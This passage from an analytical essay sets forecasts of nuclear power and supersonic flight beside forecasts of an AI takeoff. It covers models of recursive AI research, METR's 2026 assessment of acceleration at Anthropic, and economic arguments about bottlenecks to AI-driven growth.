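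Before the oil crisis of 1973, forecasters expected electricity use in industrial countries to keep growing by 7 or 8 per cent a year. At 7 per cent, American use would have increased 6.6-fold between 1972 and 2000, but it only slightly more than doubled. New power stations are needed only to replace old ones or to meet growth in demand, and demand grew about a fifth as much as forecast. The middle of the AEC's 1972 range was about 1,160 gigawatts. Dividing this by five gives about 230, compared with the 98 the country had. By this rough measure, weak demand accounts for more of the error than all other causes together, although expensive new plants also reduced demand by raising electricity prices.

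Orders and cancellations fit this explanation. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* describes how, around 1974, companies faced harder terms from lenders and began to doubt that demand would keep growing. They finished none of the reactors they ordered after 1973, and 40 per cent of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island.

In 1979 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, estimated that US nuclear capacity would reach 152 gigawatts if regulators issued no more construction permits but companies finished every plant that already had one (GAO 1979). Regulators did not freeze permits, yet capacity reached only about 100 gigawatts. Companies abandoned many plants they already had permission to build, though new rules had made some of those plants more expensive to finish.

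### Delay, vetoes and accidents

Delay is expensive even when it adds no work. Suppose a plant costs $4 billion in materials, equipment and wages, and its owner borrows an equal part of this at the end of each of N years. At an interest rate r, the total on opening day, in billions of dollars, is

(4/N) × ((1 + r)ᴺ − 1)/r

| | 5 per cent interest | 10 per cent interest |
|---|---|---|
| Built in five years | $4.4 billion | $4.9 billion |
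| Same work spread over ten years | $5.0 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Built in five years, then idle for five | $5.6 billion | $7.9 billion |

A delay costs most at the end of construction, when the owner has borrowed all the money but has no electricity to sell. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, interest makes up almost half the total cost of the idle plant, close to the American average of 46 per cent that Gilbert and colleagues cite from Lovering's study.

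Such delays often happen because several public bodies must agree. If ten bodies each have an independent 95 per cent chance of approving a plant, the chance that all ten approve is about 60 per cent. The Long Island Lighting Company had nearly finished its Shoreham plant in New York state when Suffolk County decided in 1983 that people could not safely evacuate the area, and refused to take part in an emergency plan. The state government supported the county. In 1989 the company agreed to close the plant, which had cost more than $5 billion and never entered commercial service.

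Liability law, by contrast, helped nuclear power. In 1957 Congress limited what the industry would have to pay after a catastrophic accident. Without that limit, private companies might not have built reactors. Gilbert and colleagues call such limits a hidden subsidy, since the public would pay the rest. They cite an estimate that the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan cost $166 billion.

An accident at one plant can also affect plants owned by unrelated companies. After Fukushima, world nuclear output fell sharply for two years, and Germany later closed all its reactors. The World Nuclear Association attributes four of the seven closures in 2025 to political decisions.

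### Hall's case against regulation

J. Storrs Hall argues in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018) that regulation was the main reason many promised technologies never arrived. Americans' energy use per person grew until the 1970s and then stopped growing. Hall observes that the failed forecasts of the 1960s were mostly about machines that need a lot of power. He argues that regulators, lawsuits and a growing hostility to energy use made such machines too expensive, even though people still wanted them. Nuclear power is his main example. He also blames liability suits for the collapse of the American light aircraft industry, which delivered about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994.

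Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, finds that reactor costs went from falling rapidly to rising rapidly in the late 1960s and 1970s, and calls the change a disruption. The number of American regulatory guides on reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply.

The best argument against blaming American regulators and courts is that forecasts also failed where they had no power. The IAEA expected 640 gigawatts in the centrally planned economies, where no citizen could hold up a plant in court, but those countries had about 45 in 2000. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 and the collapse of the Soviet economy explain some of that shortfall, but neither was caused by excessive licensing. Koomey and colleagues also doubt that the early fall in American costs is a good guide to the cost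 of later plants, because it came from small demonstration reactors and from plants that manufacturers sold at fixed prices. Even the recent Korean reactors, at around $2,000 a kilowatt, cost at least as much as typical reactors begun in the 1970s.

Hall is probably right that regulation is a large part of why American reactors cost much more than Korean ones. But regulation does not explain most of the gap between forecast and actual capacity. If the rough estimate of demand is correct, the United States might have had a little over twice its present nuclear capacity had reactors stayed cheap, which is still less than a third of the AEC's lowest forecast.

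### Concorde's customers

In the late 1960s the Federal Aviation Administration, which was managing an American project to build a supersonic airliner, expected a market for about 500 such aircraft by 1990. Airlines took options on more than 70 Concordes, which Britain and France were developing together, and reserved 122 of the larger American aircraft, which Boeing was designing. Congress stopped funding the Boeing aircraft in 1971, before the company had built one. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the British and French national airlines.

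Concorde used a great deal of fuel. At twice the speed of sound, its wings produced about 7 units of lift for each unit of drag, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747 at its normal speed. Concorde's engines turned perhaps a third more of the fuel's energy into useful work, but the aircraft weighed about twice as much per seat. The fuel needed per seat was therefore roughly

(17/7) × (3/4) × 2 ≈ 3.6

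times that of a 747. On a flight from London to New York, this meant about 190 extra gallons for each seat. At the fuel prices of early 1973 the extra fuel cost around $23, and by 1980 it cost around $165.

### The ban or the fuel bill?

The FAA proposed a ban on civil supersonic flight over American land in 1970 and imposed it in the spring of 1973. Aerospace America (2026) traces the ban to complaints about annoyance and damage from military aircraft. The airlines could see the ban coming. Pan American and TWA, Concorde's two most important foreign customers, gave up their options in January 1973, and most other airlines followed. The oil embargo did not begin until that October, so expensive fuel cannot have been the original reason they withdrew.

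Pan American explained that Concorde had a shorter range, carried less and cost more to operate than the new wide-bodied jets, so passengers would have to pay much higher fares. Concorde also cost at least as much to buy as a 747 but had little more than a quarter of the seats. Its speed let it make more trips, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

Routes over the sea show what might have happened without the ban. London and Paris to New York was probably the best supersonic market in the world, and the American ban hardly affected it. Yet it supported only about a dozen aircraft, even though the British and French governments had written off their development costs. British Airways made an operating profit on Concorde in later years, but would have struggled to if it had paid full price for the aircraft. The Soviet state airline could fly the country's own supersonic airliner,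 the Tu-144, over land. It ran only 55 passenger flights between Moscow and Alma-Ata in 1977 and 1978 before ending the service, partly because the aircraft was unreliable.

Concorde therefore failed because it cost too much per seat, and the later rise in fuel prices made a revival harder. The ban on supersonic flight over American land probably harmed possible successors more than it harmed Concorde. Because the ban limited speed instead of noise, it would have applied even to an aircraft with a quiet boom, so manufacturers had little reason to develop one.

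This may now change. On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days. The agency published a proposal on 2 July 2026, almost thirteen months later. Under the proposal, an operator would need the FAA's approval, and the boom could raise the air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026). Concorde's boom was about eighteen times as strong. The public had until 17 August to comment, according to Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026), and the old ban was still in force that month. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) reports that Congress was also considering a related bill. Daleo's *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (2026) notes that the president's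 order calls for final noise standards by mid-2027.

The FAA (2026) says aircraft can now fly supersonically without the boom reaching the ground. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the surface, which bends the shock wave back upwards if the aircraft is high enough and not much faster than sound. At 1.2 times the speed of sound, a flight from New York to Los Angeles would spend about 3.1 hours at cruising speed instead of 4.4. To cover the extra fuel and a new type of aircraft, airlines would need enough passengers willing to pay more to save about 75 minutes.

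## AI takeoff: the forecasts and the record to December 2026

Fission and supersonic airliners have long records, but the outcome of AI takeoff is still open. A takeoff would be a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI doing AI research, with a large economic change expected to follow. That change would also depend on adoption, energy supply and law, but AI research has to speed up first.

### A physical argument and a recursive one

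The physical argument starts from the human brain, which sets a lower bound on possible intelligence. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and can do physics, and nothing suggests that it is the best arrangement of matter for the purpose. It evolved under the constraints that it be made of cells, run on a forager's diet and fit through the birth canal. Transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons, a comparison that *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) takes from Bostrom. A company that has trained one capable model can also copy it onto as many computers as it can afford, whereas every new human physicist needs some 25 years of upbringing and schooling.

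Some philosophers, including John Searle, argue that intelligence or understanding can arise only from biology. Fisher and Severini add that whether a machine counts as intelligent depends partly on the beliefs of whoever is judging. These objections have limited bearing on takeoff, because a takeoff requires machines that can do research, and people can check research by its results whether or not the machine understands anything.

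In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. That doesn't follow from the premises, because each improvement might be smaller or take longer than the last. The brain shows what is possible, but not how quickly one improvement will follow another.

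The modern version of Good's claim is about pace. According to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), some economic models predict that automated AI research could compress many years of progress into months. Other models do not, and much of the difference depends on the value of one parameter.

### The research loop

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and the stock of computers stays fixed. Let E be the total research effort so far, and let A be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work a given computer gets done in a day. Then a simple model is

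A = Eʳ and dE/dt = kA

where k is a constant. The first equation describes how progress depends on effort: each doubling of E multiplies A by 2ʳ. The second closes the loop, because more efficient software does more research per day.

Each doubling of cumulative effort, E, takes twice as much new work as the doubling before it. But the AI now works 2ʳ times as fast, so the doubling takes 2/2ʳ times as long. If r is above one, meaning that each doubling of E more than doubles software efficiency, each doubling is quicker than the last and growth accelerates. If r is exactly one, the doublings all take the same time, and if it is below one, they get slower.

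The table uses invented numbers to show one case on each side of the threshold. In both cases, the first doubling of effort takes a year.

| Doubling of effort | Efficiency triples each time: months taken | Efficiency so far | Efficiency rises by half each time: months taken | Efficiency so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 3× | 12 | 1.5× |
| Second | 8 | 9× | 16 | 2.3× |
| Third | 5.3 | 27× | 21 | 3.4× |
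| Fourth | 3.6 | 81× | 28 | 5.1× |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 243× | 38 | 7.6× |

Efficiency grows 243-fold in about two years and seven months above the threshold, compared with less than eightfold in nearly ten years below it. The fast case also implies that an endless series of further doublings would fit inside 36 months, which is absurd. Eventually r must fall below one, as researchers use up the easy improvements and the software approaches the limits of the hardware. A takeoff only needs r to stay above one long enough to make a large difference.

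The model already allows for ideas getting harder to find, and the history of chips shows why that alone does not settle whether AI will take off. The number of researchers needed to double chip density has risen 18-fold since the early 1970s, or a little over four doublings of effort. Density doubled about twenty times over roughly the same period, so by this rough count r was around five, far above the threshold. Chips still did not take off, because people were doing most of the research and denser chips did not increase the number of people available to do it.

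Estimates of r for AI software are much less certain. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers both columns of the table, with a middle value of 1.2. They thought a fully automated research loop would probably fit more than three years of progress into one year, and saw about a one-in-five chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress.

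### Computing power for experiments

The model also assumes that AI can improve software by doing more research with a fixed stock of computers. But researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works, which takes computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that neither researchers nor computers are much use alone, since researchers have to run experiments to sort good ideas from bad, and running experiments requires ideas to test.

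How much this matters depends on how well one input can replace the other. Let L be research labour, human or artificial, and C the computing power for experiments, both starting at one. If they replace each other poorly, the rate of progress might be

Y = 2/(1/C + 1/L)

With C fixed, ten times as much labour raises progress by a factor of 1.8, a hundred times as much raises it by 1.98, and no amount of labour can more than double it. The elasticity of substitution here is 0.5. At an elasticity of one, the formula becomes Y = √(C × L), and ten times the labour raises progress by a factor of 3.2 and a hundred times by a factor of ten, with no upper limit.

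If the elasticity is low, the research loop stalls even if r is high. However many artificial researchers there were, they would soon be waiting for experiments to finish, and progress could go only as fast as companies could buy chips.

Davidson replied to this objection in 2025. Economists' low estimates of the elasticity come mostly from ordinary workers and machines, and he doubts that they apply to AI research. He argues that better researchers choose better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop the unpromising ones early. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments of a given kind, and some improvements, such as better ways of using a finished model, need few large experiments. He adds that the largest models have grown so fast that companies can run fewer full-scale experiments than they once could, yet progress has not slowed.

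The data don't show which of these views is right. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from the spending of four AI companies. One version of their calculation gave about 2.6, which means the inputs replace each other easily, but another, which allowed for the growing size of the best models, gave roughly zero. Later that year, Anson Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, argued that resolving the debate would require experiments, such as giving researchers different amounts of compute and measuring what they achieve. No company has published the results of such an experiment.

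A similar bottleneck can exist within research labour. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half deciding what to try, and neither activity can replace the other. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could produce at most twice as much useful code. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, used this reasoning to question how much research had sped up because of faster coding. A company could test more ideas at lower cost and still find good ones about as often as before.

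### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

Forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. The examples below are hand-picked, so the proportion that proved correct doesn't show how accurate AI forecasts are overall, but the pattern of errors is informative.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not before 2000 | Nobody came close |
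| Survey of AI researchers, 2016: AI writes a good high-school essay | 2026 | Chatbots could do it by about 2023 |
| Same survey: a robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | No robot could by then |
| Paid forecasters, 2021: best score on a test of competition mathematics in mid-2022 | 13 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | Late 2022 |
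| Tournament of forecasters, 2022: gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 9 per cent chance (AI experts), 2 per cent (skilled forecasters) | July 2025 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: progress on measured quantities | Scenario's pace | About 65 per cent of that pace, later revised to 75 |
| Greenblatt: how much AI speeds up AI progress in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | Roughly 1.7 times at Anthropic by November, on one reading of METR's figures |

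Since 2020, forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI can do with text, code and mathematics. They were further off on robots, where they expected too much. I. J. Good, who forecast the full transition to superhuman machines, expected it far too early.

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT. He expected companies to turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for, public excitement to peak around 2023, and AI assistants that can take actions to arrive by 2026. Few people then expected such a future, and his picture of it was very accurate, though he was wrong that the excitement would fade in 2024. The story stops in 2026, before any takeoff, so it supports his judgement about capabilities but doesn't test the argument for recursive self-improvement.

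*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but the quantities they could measure had moved at only about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July more data had raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. Authors who grade themselves may be lenient, though these two published a score that showed slower progress than they had predicted.

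More moderate forecasters also had to revise. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged that progress was only somewhat faster than before. METR measures how long a software task, in human working time, a model can complete with 50 per cent reliability. That length had doubled about every 210 days historically and about every 135 days in 2025, but without the jump that he had thought possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

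Surveys of experts give later dates, but they deserve limited weight. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The organisers also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation fully, and the answer was 2116, although the two questions sound nearly the same. The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Fisher and Severini criticise the sampling in the older surveys that Bostrom relied on. Only 31 per cent of those invited answered, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the surveyors had organised, so people who already took the subject seriously were probably over-represented.

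### A faster year at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the research loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR's staff examine internal data and interview about fifteen employees over eleven weeks. Chan and Huamani (2026) observe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most earlier details about the technology and its risks had come from the AI companies themselves.

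According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

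The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. That might mean that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later gains, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz also considers whether the public models show a single jump in 2026 and otherwise the old rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they show the faster pace continuing.

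Readers cannot check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR disclosed that one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic, which that person declined. The redactions and the job offer don't make the estimate wrong, but they are reasons to want a second assessment at another company.

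Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger gain for researchers. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If the two normally contribute equally and compute grows at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, allows for a factor of two to three. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must rise four- to ninefold. The easiest ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which brings the estimated increase in labour to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

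The agreement between ten and twelve is only limited reassurance, because the ten depends on several assumptions about how research works and people judge their own speed badly. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed that it had saved them time. Newer models do seem to make programmers faster, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), though the same kind of trial no longer measures the effect reliably. In the spring, Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of only about 1.6. Engineering is only part of research, but a rise from 1.6 to ten in half a year would be surprising.

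Computing power may also explain more than METR's 80 per cent allows. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more compute for experiments, which is a separate budget from the compute that trains the final model. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

L⁰·⁵⁵ × C⁰·⁴⁵

If labour and experiment compute both double, progress doubles, but if only labour doubles, progress rises by 46 per cent. On this accounting, AI's share of the acceleration is less than half. One could still credit AI with the rest, since the company bought the compute because of AI. But the distinction matters for a takeoff, because AI can add labour in minutes by copying itself and cannot add data centres that way.

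Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI has doubled the pace of progress. In early November the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that models from July might have crossed a separate early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that these models posed little catastrophic risk.

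This is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, which nobody could have said with confidence two years ago, but it is much weaker evidence of a takeoff. A pace that doubles once and then holds steady gives ten years of progress in five. If the research loop is above its threshold, the pace should keep rising even when nobody adds people or chips. One year of scores with such a wide interval can't show that, especially since experiment compute was also growing. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of this. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

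### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

A second piece of evidence comes from OpenAI. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and measure its errors as "loss" or "perplexity", where lower is better. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record for 13 models, tested on the same text from the company's code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On their fit, the logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

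The break is striking, but AI may not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong proposes a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed for two years to train bigger base models, and when it solved those problems in early 2026, two years of human research and unused computing power took effect all at once. If so, the slope after February combines steady progress with catching up, and it will flatten once the backlog is gone. Whether it does should be clear after a few more models.

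Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. When Kaplan and Pachocki discussed loss as a basis for limits on development, Kaplan pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Broader measures of capability have no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this gap, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output when working on a problem. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, did find acceleration on three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and people can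 invent a better method like this without any recursive loop.

### 2027 or much later?

METR's assessment changed some forecasts sharply. One milestone that Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, tracks is an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers. Between the start of 2026 and April, Kokotajlo moved the date by which he saw even odds of reaching this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

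After METR released its figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpreted them as showing that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast and was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

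They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and mid-2028 by extending staff reports of their own speed-up. Their main model simulates many possible histories. When they kept only those in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, the median date was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the speed-up in May to have been only 1.2.

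The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most of them extrapolate from a year or two of data, much of it from Anthropic. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3, which would move several of the dates back. In August, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model missed this but reached no strong conclusion. The surprise is a reason to expect faster progress, but also to trust the model's next date less.

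Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, expects full automation to take much longer. He has long argued that research effort cannot make up for a shortage of computing power and data, so he expects a feedback loop that runs on software alone to stall. Someone who holds that view can accept METR's estimate and still expect the acceleration to level off.

Fisher and Severini argue that such disputes rest more on beliefs about history than on technical knowledge. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, from "skeptics". The two groups disagree about whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how much history to use for prediction, and whether innovation outpaces the bottlenecks it meets. Growth accelerates if it does, stays steady if the two keep level, and stagnates if innovation falls behind. Kurzweil sees exponential progress running back to the Big Bang,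 while the forecaster Theodore Modis sees the middle of an S-shaped curve that will flatten. Neither kind of curve has been reliable. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extended a law of acceleration and expected progress to become practically vertical by 2025. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since reached about 92 per cent.

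They are right about forecasts that span centuries, which no experiment can test, but their claim that the answers "are not liable to scientific proof" is too strong for the next few years. The parameter r and the elasticity of substitution roughly measure the race between innovation and bottlenecks, and a company could estimate both by varying its researchers' computing power. The forecasts still depend on which history the forecaster relies on. Lifland and colleagues give most weight to the past year at one company, while Erdil gives more to the longer record of bottlenecks. But the earliest of these forecasts can be checked soon. If no AI outperforms top experts by the end of 2028, and there has been no deliberate slowdown, the forecasters who expected such an AI in 2027 or soon after will have been wrong about the speed of the loop.

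## From capable AI to a changed economy: costs, bottlenecks and rules

Even if AI beats top experts before the end of 2028, as some forecasters expect, a hospital that wanted to use it would still have to connect it to patient records, settle who is liable for its mistakes and persuade doctors to rely on it. How fast capable AI changes the economy depends on how much of each job it speeds up and on what happens to the rest of the job.

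### Why a faster step may not make a fast process

Imagine a company that takes 100 days to develop a skin cream: 80 days of chemistry, design and paperwork, and 20 days of waiting to see whether volunteers develop a rash. If AI does the desk work instantly, the company still needs 20 days, so the whole process is five times as fast. In general, if steps that take up a share p of the time become s times as fast, the whole process becomes

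1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With p at 0.8, a tenfold speed-up of those steps makes the whole 3.6 times as fast and a hundredfold speed-up makes it 4.8 times as fast, but no speed-up can take it past five. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer brings limited gains. The same reasoning limits how much faster coding can speed up AI research.

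The limit of five holds only while the other 20 days stay as they are. If the company finds a two-day test on cultured skin that regulators accept, the process becomes 50 times as fast. The company also has more reason to look for such a test, because waiting has gone from a fifth of the time to all of it.

### Weak links

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. If production needs many different tasks and none can easily replace another, the scarcest task, which they call a weak link, limits total output. The usual example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

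Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who observes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Over that half-century, the American economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

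In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI. They showed that growth could explode if AI automated every task in producing both goods and ideas, but that tasks which are essential and hard to improve might prevent this. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, have since put numbers on the argument. Let s be the share of GDP that now pays for some set of tasks, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution, here how easily one task can stand in for another. If machines did those tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

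(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity σ | Gain from unlimited software (2 per cent of GDP) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by less than 20 per cent. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the elasticity chosen, which nobody has measured in an economy where machines do all the office work.

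"Nothing else changed" also assumes that the displaced office workers stay idle. If they could share in every remaining task and do it as well as it is done now, the gain at 0.3 would be about 78 per cent. That figure is too high for the first few years, since a tax lawyer can't rewire a house without training, but retraining would make the true gain larger than the formula implies.

The two economists then assume that automation spreads over time and speeds up research. If machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti suggest that several tasks will need people for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or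 helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If such tasks made up 5 per cent of the total, unlimited automation of the other 95 per cent would make output only about 3.6 times as large.

Jones and Tonetti support the model with a historical estimate. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they estimate, the private business sector would have lost 87 per cent of its later growth in total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital. By this account, most of that growth came from automating more tasks, and much less came from improving the machines for tasks already automated. But the estimate depends on when each task was automated, and they asked ChatGPT for those dates, a step they call "heroic".

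Weak links may not delay the dangers of AI as much as they delay its benefits. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that an attacker needs to damage only one link, for example by using an AI to hack the financial system.

### Automating the rest

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, says disagreement about weak links largely explains why economists expect so much less from AI than its developers do. The optimists reply that an AI able to do any office job would also redesign the process around the slow steps, or build machines to do them. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones will consider. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation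 advances fast enough.

Researchers at Epoch AI have made the most careful case for very fast growth. A country can build more machines whenever it can afford them, but it can't double its workforce at will, so eventually there aren't enough people to operate the extra machines. If AI can do the work, buying computers adds to the workforce, and the extra output pays for more computers. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to this argument, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They concluded that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly make growth about ten times as fast, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Erdil's view that full automation will come late is consistent with this, since the effect could be both large and distant.

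Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates an economy in which companies invest in computing power, AI takes over more tasks, and the proceeds pay for further investment. It includes some bottlenecks, such as tasks that complement one another, but leaves out rules that might reserve the work of lawyers or judges for people. Its results are therefore best read as estimates of the growth an economy could achieve if governments allowed all the automation firms wanted.

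Once AI can do office work, physical work is the obvious bottleneck. Forethought, the Oxford research organisation, argues in *The industrial explosion* that this bottleneck would be overcome in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps increasing physical output tenfold within a few years. That figure is roughly the product of three guesses in the essay: workers become twice as productive, better-run organisations get three times as much done, and the number of manual workers doubles, presumably as office workers change jobs. In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers and build more robots, doubling their number about once a year. The third stage is nanotechnology.

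AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar doubling time by a different method. It uses the US government's input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to work out how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own equipment.

Robot production now doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. At that rate, output would grow about tenfold in a decade, whereas doubling every year would multiply it about a thousandfold. Most parts are plentiful except the precision reducer, a gear unit that turns a motor's fast spin into slow, accurate movement of a joint. Reducer makers could still supply enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, some 30 times current output. For now, the time it takes to open new factories limits production more than the supply of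 reducers does.

An annual doubling also requires people to reinvest nearly everything the robots produce. If they spend half of it on houses and holidays, each doubling takes about twice as long. As with Drexler's replicators, knowing that the doubling time is short doesn't help predict when the first self-sufficient factory will open.

### "Normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to take decades to change the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy gradually. They divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review in the legal journal Jotwell, training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. By this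 classification, most advances in generative AI so far have been inventions.

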